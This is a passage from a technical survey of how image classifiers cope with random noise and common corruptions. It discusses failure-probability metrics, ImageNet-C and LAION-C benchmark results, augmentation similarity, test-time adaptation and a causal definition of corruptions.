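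Most results were close to the formula's predictions. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. But PGD finds a nearby error that may not be the nearest, so the true distances may be shorter.

The formula can be far off for an individual image. With $\sigma = 0.08$, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A half-space that close would contain 38% of the noisy copies, so unless the network labels about that many of them "indri", the indri region isn't a half-space.

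The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes no assumption about the shape of $E$. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies is in $E$, and $\mu$ is less than one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

A half-space reaches this maximum. For any classifier that misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the copies are therefore within 0.23 of an error.

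The inequality does not bound the distance from the clean image to its nearest error. Suppose a classifier is wrong only on images more than 38.96 away from a clean 224×224 picture. About 1% of the noisy copies are that far away, and the median noisy copy is about 0.16 from an error, but the clean picture is about 39 from its nearest error. Mistakes under noise therefore do not prove that an adversarial change to the clean image exists. The evidence that one exists comes from experiments in which real networks behaved roughly like half-spaces.

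Ford and colleagues also measured the distances that the inequality does cover, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. For all five networks, these distances were close to the maximum the inequality allows. A network would have to make fewer mistakes under noise to move errors much further from noisy images.

### Why the link does not extend to fog

Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so it is equally likely to reach an error region of a given size and distance wherever that region lies. Fog and blur move an image a long way in a few particular directions. A classifier with no errors within a distance of 1 of an image can still misclassify a foggy version at a distance of 39, and one that classifies the foggy version correctly can still make an error very close to the original image in another direction.

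Ford and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10-C. The figures are average accuracies over the five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise up to $\sigma=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
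| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training raised the overall average by 4.6 points but lowered accuracy in fog by 17.7. In the most severe fog, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2%. Accuracy rose greatly for glass blur but fell slightly for defocus blur.

The losses may occur because fog and low contrast weaken the patterns that identify an object. If a pattern differs from its background by 0.1 and fog removes four fifths of the contrast, a difference of 0.02 remains. A classifier that has learned to ignore changes of up to 0.03 may ignore this pattern too.

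Robustness gained by training with noise may not transfer to slightly compressed noise. One ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise labelled 57% of images correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was only 10% when Ford and colleagues used the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEGs, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

Ford and colleagues nevertheless recommend corruption tests to researchers working on adversarial defences. They tested several defences that had seemed to work only because they kept attacks from finding existing errors, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A failed noise test is therefore a reason for suspicion but not proof. The MNIST network did resist small changes, yet its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network.

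### The failure probability of a single image

Between the average and the worst case, one can ask how often a classifier fails on each image. Let $C$ be a distribution of random changes. The failure probability of an image is

$$F(x,y) = P_{c\sim C}\big[f(c(x))\neq y\big]$$

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure of this kind, with the classifier's label for the unaltered image in place of $y$. A classifier that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect score on this measure. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) therefore uses the correct label and averages over all images. If $C$ is the same for every image, this average is 1 minus Hendrycks and Dietterich's expectation. The failure probability adds information only if one looks at its values for individual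 images before averaging.

Wang and colleagues give an example of a medical diagnosis network that withstands every permitted change on 80% of images but is often wrong under random noise on the other 20%. If "often" means half the time, it misdiagnoses 10% of noisy images. A second network that is right on 95% of noisy images makes half as many mistakes, so it is the better choice for noisy scanners, even if it withstands every permitted change on far fewer images.

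Estimating $F$ is difficult when failures are rare. Even if three million random changes cause no failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that $F$ is below about one in a million. Webb and colleagues instead use the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the original class. The margin is negative while the classifier keeps its answer, and their method gradually works towards zero:

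1. Draw many random changes and keep the tenth with the highest margins.
2. Make new random variations of these, keeping only variations whose margin is at least as high as the lowest one kept.
3. Repeat until the margin reaches zero, then multiply the shares from all the rounds.

If six rounds each keep a tenth of the changes, and 40% of the changes in the next round cause a failure, then $F = 0.1^6\times 0.4 = 4\times10^{-7}$. In a test on a small network that predicts car collisions, failure was possible in 172 cases. Plain random sampling with ten billion samples found no failure in eight of them, while the new method found one in all 172. A typical run took three seconds with the new method and three minutes with random sampling.

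Webb and colleagues warn that their measure may be unsuitable when there is a real attacker, for whom the nearest error matters more than how common errors are. Errors can exist even when their probability is zero.

### Tolerating a share of failures

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set a tolerance $\rho$ for the failure probability. An image counts as robust if the classifier fails under at most a share $\rho$ of the random changes:

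$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[F(x,y)\le\rho\big]$$

Suppose two classifiers both fail 1% of the time on average. The first fails on 1% of images under every corruption and never fails on the rest. The second fails on every image, but only under 1% of the corruptions.

| | Concentrated | Scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Robust images with $\rho = 5\%$ | 99% | 100% |
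| Robust images with $\rho = 0.5\%$ | 99% | 0% |
| Images with no failure at all | 99% | 0% |

Which classifier is better depends on the use. If a camera takes three pictures of the same object with independent noise, the scattered classifier gets at least two of them wrong about three times in 10,000, while the concentrated classifier gets all three wrong for one object in 100. But an attacker can fool the scattered classifier on every image.

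Average accuracy determines ProbAcc only to within a range. If the average failure probability is 1%, fewer than 20% of images can have a failure probability above 5%, because otherwise those images alone would push the average above 1%. ProbAcc(5%) could therefore be anywhere above 80%, up to 100%.

On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues drew random changes uniformly from an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255. Their training method minimises the average loss over the fraction of these changes that cause the highest loss.

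| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy, random changes | Accuracy under PGD | ProbAcc(1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

Their method has the highest ProbAcc. They say it beats every alternative by more than six points, but their table shows a lead of 5.65 points over the best alternative, an adversarial method called DALE. PGD attacks on their method succeed for almost every image.

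The half-space relation helps explain how a classifier can withstand 99% of random changes to an image and still be so easy to attack. A random value between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon/\sqrt3$. With a flat boundary and a failure probability of 1%, the nearest error is then about $2.33\,\varepsilon/\sqrt3$ away. If all $n$ pixel values matter equally, an attacker who changes each by an amount $a$ moves the image by $a\sqrt n$ towards the boundary. Reaching it requires

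$$a = \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{3n}}\,\varepsilon$$

For CIFAR-10, with $n = 3{,}072$, this is 2.4% of the budget. Tolerating a 1% failure rate therefore allows errors at distances from the image much smaller than the nominal budget.

Robey and colleagues see the same geometry as an advantage. They prove for a simplified two-class problem that the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy disappears as the number of dimensions grows, provided the tolerance is above zero. This is reassuring if the concern is random noise, but the conflict disappears because the requirement becomes so weak in high dimensions.

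A small tolerance is also hard to check. With 100 random changes per image, a tolerance of 1% allows one failure. An image with a true failure probability of 2% should not pass, but it would about 40% of the time. Estimating the average doesn't have this problem, because errors on individual images largely cancel out. Wang and colleagues found that one random change per image was often enough to estimate it.

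### A sliding scale from average to worst

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, combine the losses on one image in a way that gives large losses more influence as a number $q$ increases:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\big)^{1/q}\Big]$$

With $q=1$, this is the average loss under random changes, and it approaches the largest loss as $q$ grows. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, each image contributes $F^{1/q}$. The concentrated classifier scores 1% for every $q$, while the scattered classifier scores 1% at $q=1$, 63% at $q=10$ and 95.5% at $q=100$.

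Rice and colleagues measured a smooth loss on CIFAR-10 within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03. Lower figures are better.

| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random changes | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Training with random changes gives the lowest loss up to $q=10$, and adversarial training gives the lowest from $q=100$. Choosing between them means choosing a value of $q$, but Robey and colleagues object that $q$ has no clear meaning in terms of robustness. A tolerance of 1% is easier to interpret than a $q$ of 100.

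The scale also works for changes that exceed a norm budget. Rice and colleagues applied it to small rotations, changes of scale, crops and mirror images. On the first 1,000 test images, the ordinary network's loss rose from 0.444 on average to 5.625 for the worst transformation they found, a factor of about 13. The factor for the pixel changes was 40. Random sampling comes closer to the worst case for rotations because a rotation has only one setting, whereas an attacker can choose thousands of pixel values separately.

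### Does adversarial training also help with random changes?

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods using 229 models trained on seven datasets. It concludes that adversarial training generally also improves robustness to random changes, but that training for random changes does little to improve robustness to attacks.

This conclusion depends partly on which images they count. Their scores for random changes include only images that the network labels correctly when clean, which hides the loss of clean accuracy. Multiplying ProbAcc by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network labels correctly both when clean and under at least 99% of random changes. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.03:

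| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attacks | ProbAcc(1%), correctly labelled images only | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| Robey and colleagues' approach | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46% | 98.0% | 82.2% |

Adversarial training scores highest when only correctly labelled images are counted, but lowest when all images are counted. Simple training with random noise is best for small random changes across all images. Robey and colleagues' approach led adversarial training by one point here, compared with about six in their own experiments.

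When the random changes are four times as large, up to 0.12, adversarial training also does better measured over all images. The adversarially trained network is right both before and after the change 79.5% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the network trained with uniform noise. So adversarial training can help with strong noise, but it also lowers clean accuracy, and for small random changes its benefit doesn't make up for that loss.

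Zhang and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a classifier that keeps giving the same wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. That is a good objection to prediction constancy, but it doesn't apply to Robey and colleagues' formula, which requires the correct label, so an image the classifier always gets wrong already counts as a failure.

### Applying a tolerance to ordinary corruptions

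"Probabilistic robustness" has several meanings. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses it for the probability that a random change to one image does not cause a mistake, and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* for the probability that the prediction stays the same. Robey and colleagues' score is a share of images. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that in work on guarantees, the probability can also refer to drawing a random image instead of a random change. For the scattered classifier, the average probability of a correct answer is 99%, but the share of images with a guarantee against every change is zero.

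Most of these experiments use small random changes to pixel values, but the failure probability works equally well for fog or blur if $c$ is drawn from a distribution of ordinary corruptions. If all 75 corruptions in ImageNet-C are equally likely, a tolerance of 5% allows three failures per image. A model that fails on an image only at the three highest severities of fog still counts as robust there, but a fourth failure would exceed the tolerance.

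When corruptions are weighted by realistic frequencies, a classifier can stay within the tolerance even if it always fails on a rare corruption. In the earlier road-sign camera example, dense fog accounts for 2% of the corrupted images. A classifier that is always wrong in dense fog and always right otherwise has a failure probability of 2% on every image, so with a tolerance of 5% it counts as robust on every image. Setting a separate tolerance for each corruption type and severity would prevent this.

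## What the classifier has seen before the test

Suppose two classifiers both label 80% of foggy road signs correctly, but one was trained on thousands of foggy pictures and the other on none. The formulas so far give both the same score in fog, because they include the finished classifier $f$ but not its training data.

Someone who needs a classifier for foggy roads has no reason to prefer the second one. On this view, only performance on the relevant corruptions matters, however the classifier achieves it. Training on expected conditions is good engineering, and a manufacturer who knew about fog and left it out of training would be careless.

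The opposing view is that robustness means coping with corruptions that nobody prepared the classifier for. The main argument for this view is that nobody can list every corruption that will occur in use. A classifier that copes with fog without having seen it may also cope with smoke or dust, whereas a good score after training on fog is little evidence that it will cope with either. The two sides disagree partly about whether a benchmark's corruptions are the conditions of use or a small sample from a much larger, unknown set.

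### The rule against training on the test corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula fits the first view, but their rules for ImageNet-C follow the second. They want the benchmark to measure performance on novel corruptions, and point out that people easily cope with new Instagram filters. They therefore ask researchers not to train networks on the benchmark's corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. Researchers may train on any other dataset and use standard changes such as cropping and mirroring, or other distortions such as uniform noise. To choose a network's settings during development, they can use four extra corruption types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation.

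This rule excludes the exact test corruptions but not similar ones. Uniform noise looks much like Gaussian noise, and another dataset may contain many blurred or compressed photographs.

Of the 53 studies that Drenkow and colleagues reviewed, 33 kept known corruptions out of the training data, although the reviewers acknowledge that some of the training images may have been naturally corrupted. Another 18 studies included some known corruptions in training. In ten of those 18, the training and test corruptions appeared to come from the same distribution, which the reviewers think is probably an unfair test of how a network handles rare events. They recommend exposing a network to the corruptions only in the final evaluation.

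### Measuring how similar the training was to the test

Researchers often make classifiers more robust by data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with one type of alteration at a time and tested them on motion blur, which none had been trained on. Shifting, shearing or rotating the training images still reduced errors considerably, while changing their colours did not help. The training method laid several altered copies of an image over one another, and overlapping shifted copies look like blur.

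To measure such similarities, Mintun and colleagues describe each alteration $t$ by its average effect on a neural network's internal features:

$$\phi(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}\big[h(t(x)) - h(x)\big]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer for image $x$, and $S$ is a fixed sample of 100 training images. The network was trained with only the default augmentation. Two alterations are similar if their lists $\phi$ are close, even if they change individual pixels differently.

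The minimal sample distance compares an augmentation method with a corruption. It is the distance from the average version of the corruption to the nearest of many alterations drawn from the method:

$$d(A, C) = \min_{a\in A}\big\|\phi(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[\phi(c)]\big\|$$

The set $A$ contains 100,000 sampled alterations, and $C$ is one corruption type at one severity.

Suppose $\phi$ has only two components and the average version of a corruption is at (2, 0). An augmentation method produces alterations at (0, 3) 99% of the time and at (2, 0.1) the other 1%. The minimal sample distance is 0.1, although the method's average alteration is about 3.6 away from the corruption.

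Mintun and colleagues use the nearest sample because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise. The distance between averages grew steadily as the share of impulse noise fell, so it predicted the error poorly.

They then trained classifiers with all 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between minimal sample distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that the combinations had the same order on both measures. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because the features represent it badly. Drawing more alterations can lower the minimum distance but never raise it, so distances are comparable only between samples of the same size.

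### Corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C

If augmentation helps because it resembles the test corruptions, the gains should shrink on different corruptions. To check this, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruption types and chose the ten furthest from ImageNet-C, including sparkles, wave patterns and a checkerboard that hides parts of the image. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with standard training made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and they settled on the ten before looking at results for other training methods.

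| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new set | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images. AugMix combines several common alterations, and DeepAugment distorts images using a neural network's internal features. Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform almost equally on ImageNet-C, but on the new set AugMix keeps more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth.

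Most of the improvement that Patch Gaussian keeps comes from a single corruption, blue noise sample, where its error falls by 8.3 points. Its error falls by an average of about 0.3 points across the other nine types. Mintun and colleagues concede that blue noise sample is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and that the large distance between the two may be a failure of their measure.

Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation had errors on the new set between 3.4 points lower and 1.1 points higher than on ImageNet-C, so the new set is not simply harder. This supports the explanation by similarity, though the new set has only ten corruption types and a different ten could change the figures.

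Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to the training set in ordinary machine learning, and corruptions to the test set. In this comparison, ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples. They recommend holding back some dissimilar corruptions for the final test, and consider Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra types too similar to the main ones for this purpose.

### LAION-C and training data from the web

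Keeping corruptions out of the augmentation achieves little if the original training images already contain them. Li and colleagues argue that this is now the case for the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Models now train on very large datasets such as LAION, where blurred, noisy and compressed images are common. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that a model was trained on images with the same corruptions.

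LAION-C, their replacement, therefore uses six rarer distortions. Mosaic rebuilds a picture from other photographs, up to 28 in each row and column. Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours. The others are the vertical lines, geometric shapes, stickers and brightness checkerboard described earlier. The benchmark applies each distortion at five levels to 273 images in each of 16 categories, giving 131,040 pictures in total.

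Li and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C:

- They easily found pictures in LAION that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions.
- Models scored lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories.
- The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of image features in two collections, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, but only about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

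The lower scores are weak evidence that the distortions are new to the classifier, because a distortion can also lower scores by destroying information. For example, stickers cover about 92% of the object at the highest level. The feature distance has the same weakness that Mintun and colleagues found in comparisons of averages. It can miss a small share of similar images in the training data, and a few can be enough to learn from. If one picture in 10,000 were a photo mosaic, a collection of two billion would contain 200,000 of them.

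The results, averaged over the five levels, include two general-purpose models from 2024 and an older type of network:

| Accuracy | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 37.0% | 84.4% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
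| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| Best student | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% |
| Average student | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% |

Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the best students' average of 55.2% combines results from different people.

EVA-G's success doesn't necessarily show that it can handle unexpected distortions, because a distortion that is rare on the web can still resemble something in the training procedure. EVA-G learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that such training may explain why some models do well when shapes or stickers cover the object. The evidence is mixed, since the larger BEiT-v2 model, which also trained on partly hidden images, reached 43.8% with stickers but only 11.8%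 with shapes.

The two benchmarks rank models in a similar but not identical order. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.66, so, ignoring ties, about 17% of model pairs are in the opposite order on the two benchmarks.

Li and colleagues also trained ViT-H, a large vision transformer, on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88% on LAION-C and fell only from 99.8% to 99.2% on clean images. They wanted to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them, and they ask others not to train on LAION-C. But the retrained model is better for someone who expects exactly these distortions.

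### Adapting during the test

A classifier can also learn about a corruption after training. For example, a car in a sandstorm takes thousands of pictures through the same sand, and its classifier can learn from them how the sand changes the images, even without correct labels. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argue in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in such situations because the classifier must judge each image alone.

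Their method uses batch normalisation, a step inside many networks that subtracts the mean of each internal feature and divides by its standard deviation. The network normally uses means and variances from its training images. Corruption changes the features, so the old values no longer fit. Schneider and colleagues mix the training mean $\mu_s$ with the mean $\mu_t$ of $n$ corrupted test images:

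$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

They combine the variances in the same way. The number $N$ sets how much weight the training values keep. Suppose a feature has a mean of 1.0 on the training images and 0.4 in fog. With $N=16$, eight foggy images give a combined mean of 0.8, and 48 give 0.55. The network's learned weights do not change.

Updating the batch normalization statistics lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 71.4% with a single image, 65.0% with eight and 62.2% with all the images of the same corruption type and severity. The much larger ResNeXt-101 also scores 62.2% without adaptation. A single image can help because each feature has values at many positions in the image. In the same year, *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also reported large gains from updating these statistics.

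The gains from adaptation depend on how the images arrive. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruption types and severities, adaptation reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Adapting to all 50,000 images also means collecting them all before classifying any, which a car cannot do. Successive pictures from a real camera often show the same objects, so their average features may reflect a lorry ahead as well as the weather.

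Adaptation also did little for models trained on very large datasets. It raised the mCE of the largest ResNeXt-101, which had been trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, from 45.7% to 47.3%. Schneider and colleagues suggest that training on so much data may remove the need to correct the statistics.

Later methods adapt models that process images and text together. *Mint* (2025) reports that one such method gives CLIP an average accuracy of 70.5% on CIFAR-10-C, whether the images come one at a time or in pairs. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) still uses ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, the latter only at severity 5 to save computation. Some methods carry information from one batch to the next, so an answer can depend on more images than its batch contains.

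It is unclear whether adaptation breaks the rule against training on the test corruptions, since the model learns from test images but not from their labels. *Back to Source* (2026), for example, uses LAION-C's six distortions to study continual adaptation, in which a model keeps adjusting as conditions change. After a model has adapted to many mosaic images, its answer on the next one no longer shows how it handles a distortion it has never seen.

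Prior exposure also affects comparisons with people. Each student in the LAION-C experiment saw 300 pictures with each of two distortions and could get used to them, while the models had no such opportunity. Li and colleagues used different distortions in the warm-up to prevent early practice, but the students could still learn during the experiment.

### Putting both kinds of information into the definition

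A definition can cover both views if it names the training data and the images available during the test. Let $f_T$ be the classifier that results from training on data $T$, including any augmentation. Let $B_n$ be the $n$ unlabelled images that the classifier can use when it answers, including the one it has to label. Let $d(T,c)$ measure how far corruption $c$ is from anything in the training data. Robustness is then

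$$R_{\kappa,n}(f,T) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[P\big(f_T(c(x)\mid B_n) = y\big)\;\Big|\; d(T,c)\ge\kappa\Big]$$

The condition after the bar limits the average to corruptions at a distance of at least $\kappa$ from the training data. With $\kappa = 0$ every corruption counts, as the first view requires, and if $n=1$ as well, the average is Hendrycks and Dietterich's expectation. A larger $\kappa$ gives the second view. The retrained ViT-H averages 88% on LAION-C at $\kappa=0$, but it has no LAION-C score once $\kappa$ is large enough to exclude corruptions it trained on, so its robustness to unfamiliar corruptions has to be measured on a different test set.

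An evaluator needs to specify what the batch contains as well as the number $n$. Suppose two evaluators test the same ordinary ResNet-50 and both require at least 45% accuracy on ImageNet-C.

| Images available to the classifier | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One, without adaptation | 39.2% | Fails |
| Eight with the same corruption | 48.6% | Passes |
| 50,000 with the same corruption | 50.7% | Passes |
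| Many with mixed corruptions | 39.1% | Fails |

The first evaluator rejects the network for a phone application that receives unrelated photographs from strangers. The second accepts it for a factory camera that takes pictures through the same dirty lens all day. Both are right about their own application, although the network's learned weights and the minimum accuracy are the same in each case.

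Exposure to corruptions during training can also change whether a training method counts as improving robustness. If the method must reduce the error by at least five points, Patch Gaussian passes on ImageNet-C but fails on the dissimilar corruptions.

The distance $d(T,c)$ is the hardest part to supply. The minimal sample distance works for augmentation because it compares each image before and after an alteration, but a blurred photograph from the web has no sharp original to compare it with. Developers may also keep their training data private. Even without this distance, an evaluator can state $n$, describe the batch, and test with new kinds of corruption created after the model finished training.

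## Corruptions as rare imaging conditions, and the difference from distribution shift

Training images often lack a corruption because it is rare where the images were taken. Drenkow and colleagues define a corrupted image as an unlikely outcome of the same process that produces ordinary images. They call a change in the process itself a distribution shift.

### A causal model of images and labels

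A causal model describes the process as a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Each variable gets its value from its direct causes and random noise.

| Variable | What it covers | Example for street signs | Corruptions that start there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task $T$ | The question about the image | Which sign is this? | |
| Objects $C$ | The things to recognise | Stop signs, speed limits | |
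| Environment $E$ | Weather, light and other things in the scene | Snow, dusk, a branch in front of the sign | Rain, fog, glare |
| Sensor $S$ | The camera | A moving lens | Noise, blur, lens distortion |
| Rendering $R$ | Processing after the camera has captured the scene | Saving as a JPEG | Compression, filters |

Together these variables produce the image $X$, and the image and the task determine the label $Y$. Of the 53 studies in the review, 25 focused on corruptions from the sensor, nine on those from the environment and seven on those from rendering.

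A corruption is a value of the environment, sensor or rendering that has a probability below a small threshold $\delta$. For a kind of weather $e$, this means

$$p(E = e) < \delta$$

where $p$ is the unchanged distribution. Drenkow and colleagues don't give a value for $\delta$, and they present the model as a framework for later definitions, not a finished theory. They regard robustness as a comparison between performance in rare conditions and performance in common ones. If $Z$ stands for the conditions behind an image, one way to write the comparison is

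$$G_\delta = P\big[f(X)=Y \mid p(Z)\ge\delta\big] - P\big[f(X)=Y \mid p(Z)<\delta\big]$$

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of street signs correctly in clear weather and 40% in snow, and 1% of the images show snow. If $\delta$ is 2%, snow is a corruption and the accuracy gap is 55 percentage points. The gap would be the same if only one image in a thousand showed snow.

In this model, the label depends on the object only through the image. If snow covers a stop sign completely, leaving a plain white picture, nothing links the picture to the label "stop sign". The model therefore doesn't fit the view that a pedestrian hidden by fog should still be labelled "pedestrian".

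### Testing rare conditions with soft interventions

If snow appears in 1% of images, a random test set of 1,000 contains about ten snowy pictures, which is too few for a reliable measurement. The tester can instead use a soft intervention, which replaces one variable's distribution with a distribution the tester chooses. Variables earlier in the causal chain keep their distributions.

Drenkow and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that reads street signs in a single region. In Florida, where snow is rare, a tester can increase the share of snowy scenes and check every type of sign in them. Florida's actual weather stays the same, so this tests corruption robustness. Moving the car to another country is a distribution shift, because the signs, their languages and the landscape are different.

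With the accuracies above, the overall accuracy in per cent is $95 - 55p$ when a share $p$ of the images show snow.

| Situation | Share of snow | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The original region | 1% | 94.45% |
| A test with extra snow | 50% | 67.5% |
| A move to a snowier region | 30% | 78.5% |

The test and the move use the same formula and differ only in whether anyone claims that the world has changed, which nobody can tell from the images. For example, *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) trains a classifier on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them corrupted, and tests it on 5,000 images, 90% of them corrupted. It calls this a distribution shift. Drenkow and colleagues could call it a soft intervention if the corruptions are rare in the assumed distribution. Their usage is not entirely consistent, because they say that adding many corrupted images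 to the training data creates a "false distribution shift" but recommend the same kind of oversampling for tests.

The 67.5% accuracy is not a forecast for either region, because the tester chose the share of snow in the test. If a report gives accuracy in clear weather and in snow separately, readers can forecast overall accuracy for any share of snow.

The forecast of 78.5% accuracy for the snowier region assumes that only the amount of snow changes. If the signs there also look different, accuracy might be 80% in clear weather and 30% in snow. Overall accuracy would then be 65%, a loss that a snow test in the original region cannot measure.

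Intervening on snow can also give a different result from selecting images in which it snowed. Suppose half of all images come from bright summer days and half from dim winter days, and snow falls only in winter. With snow, the classifier is right 60% of the time in bright light and 40% in dim light. Its accuracy on real snowy images is therefore 40%. Adding snow to all the images gives 50%, because half of them now show snow on a summer day. The 50% separates the effect of snow from that of winter light, but the 40% is the accuracy to expect in real snow.

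### Problems with defining corruption by rarity

Whether a condition is rare depends on how finely we divide the conditions. With $\delta$ at 0.5%, snow with a probability of 1% is not a corruption. If we split the same snow equally into light, moderate and heavy, each has a probability of about 0.33%, and all three are corruptions. If we divided clear weather into 1,000 equally likely positions of the sun, every clear picture would be corrupted. Combining variables has the same effect, since ten independent variables with ten equally likely values each give ten billion combinations, each with a probability of one in ten billion.

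For a continuous quantity such as fog thickness, the probability of any exact value is zero, so one has to use a probability density instead. The density is the probability per unit of the scale, so it depends on the scale chosen, which for fog thickness could be 1 divided by the visibility in kilometres.

| | Visibility | Thickness | Density per unit of thickness | Density per kilometre of visibility |
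|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin haze | 10 km | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Dense fog | 0.1 km | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Dense fog has a probability density 1,000 times lower than thin haze when both are measured by thickness, but ten times higher when both are measured by visibility. A threshold on probability density could therefore classify either one as the rare condition, depending on the measure, even though the weather is the same.

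Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this is a general problem. They study programs that flag unusual inputs by their low density. If $g$ is a reversible change of scale, the density in one dimension becomes

$$p_{g(X)}(g(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|g'(x)|}$$

The density falls where $g$ stretches the scale and rises where $g$ compresses it. Under weak assumptions, some change of scale makes the density the same everywhere, so that no input is rarer than any other. Another change of scale can rank the inputs by density in almost any chosen order. Le Lan and Dinh also point out that infinitely many sets contain 95% of the probability. With a bell curve, for instance, the remaining 5% could come from both ends, one end or a slice in the middle. They conclude that people have to state what they already know about which inputs are unusual.

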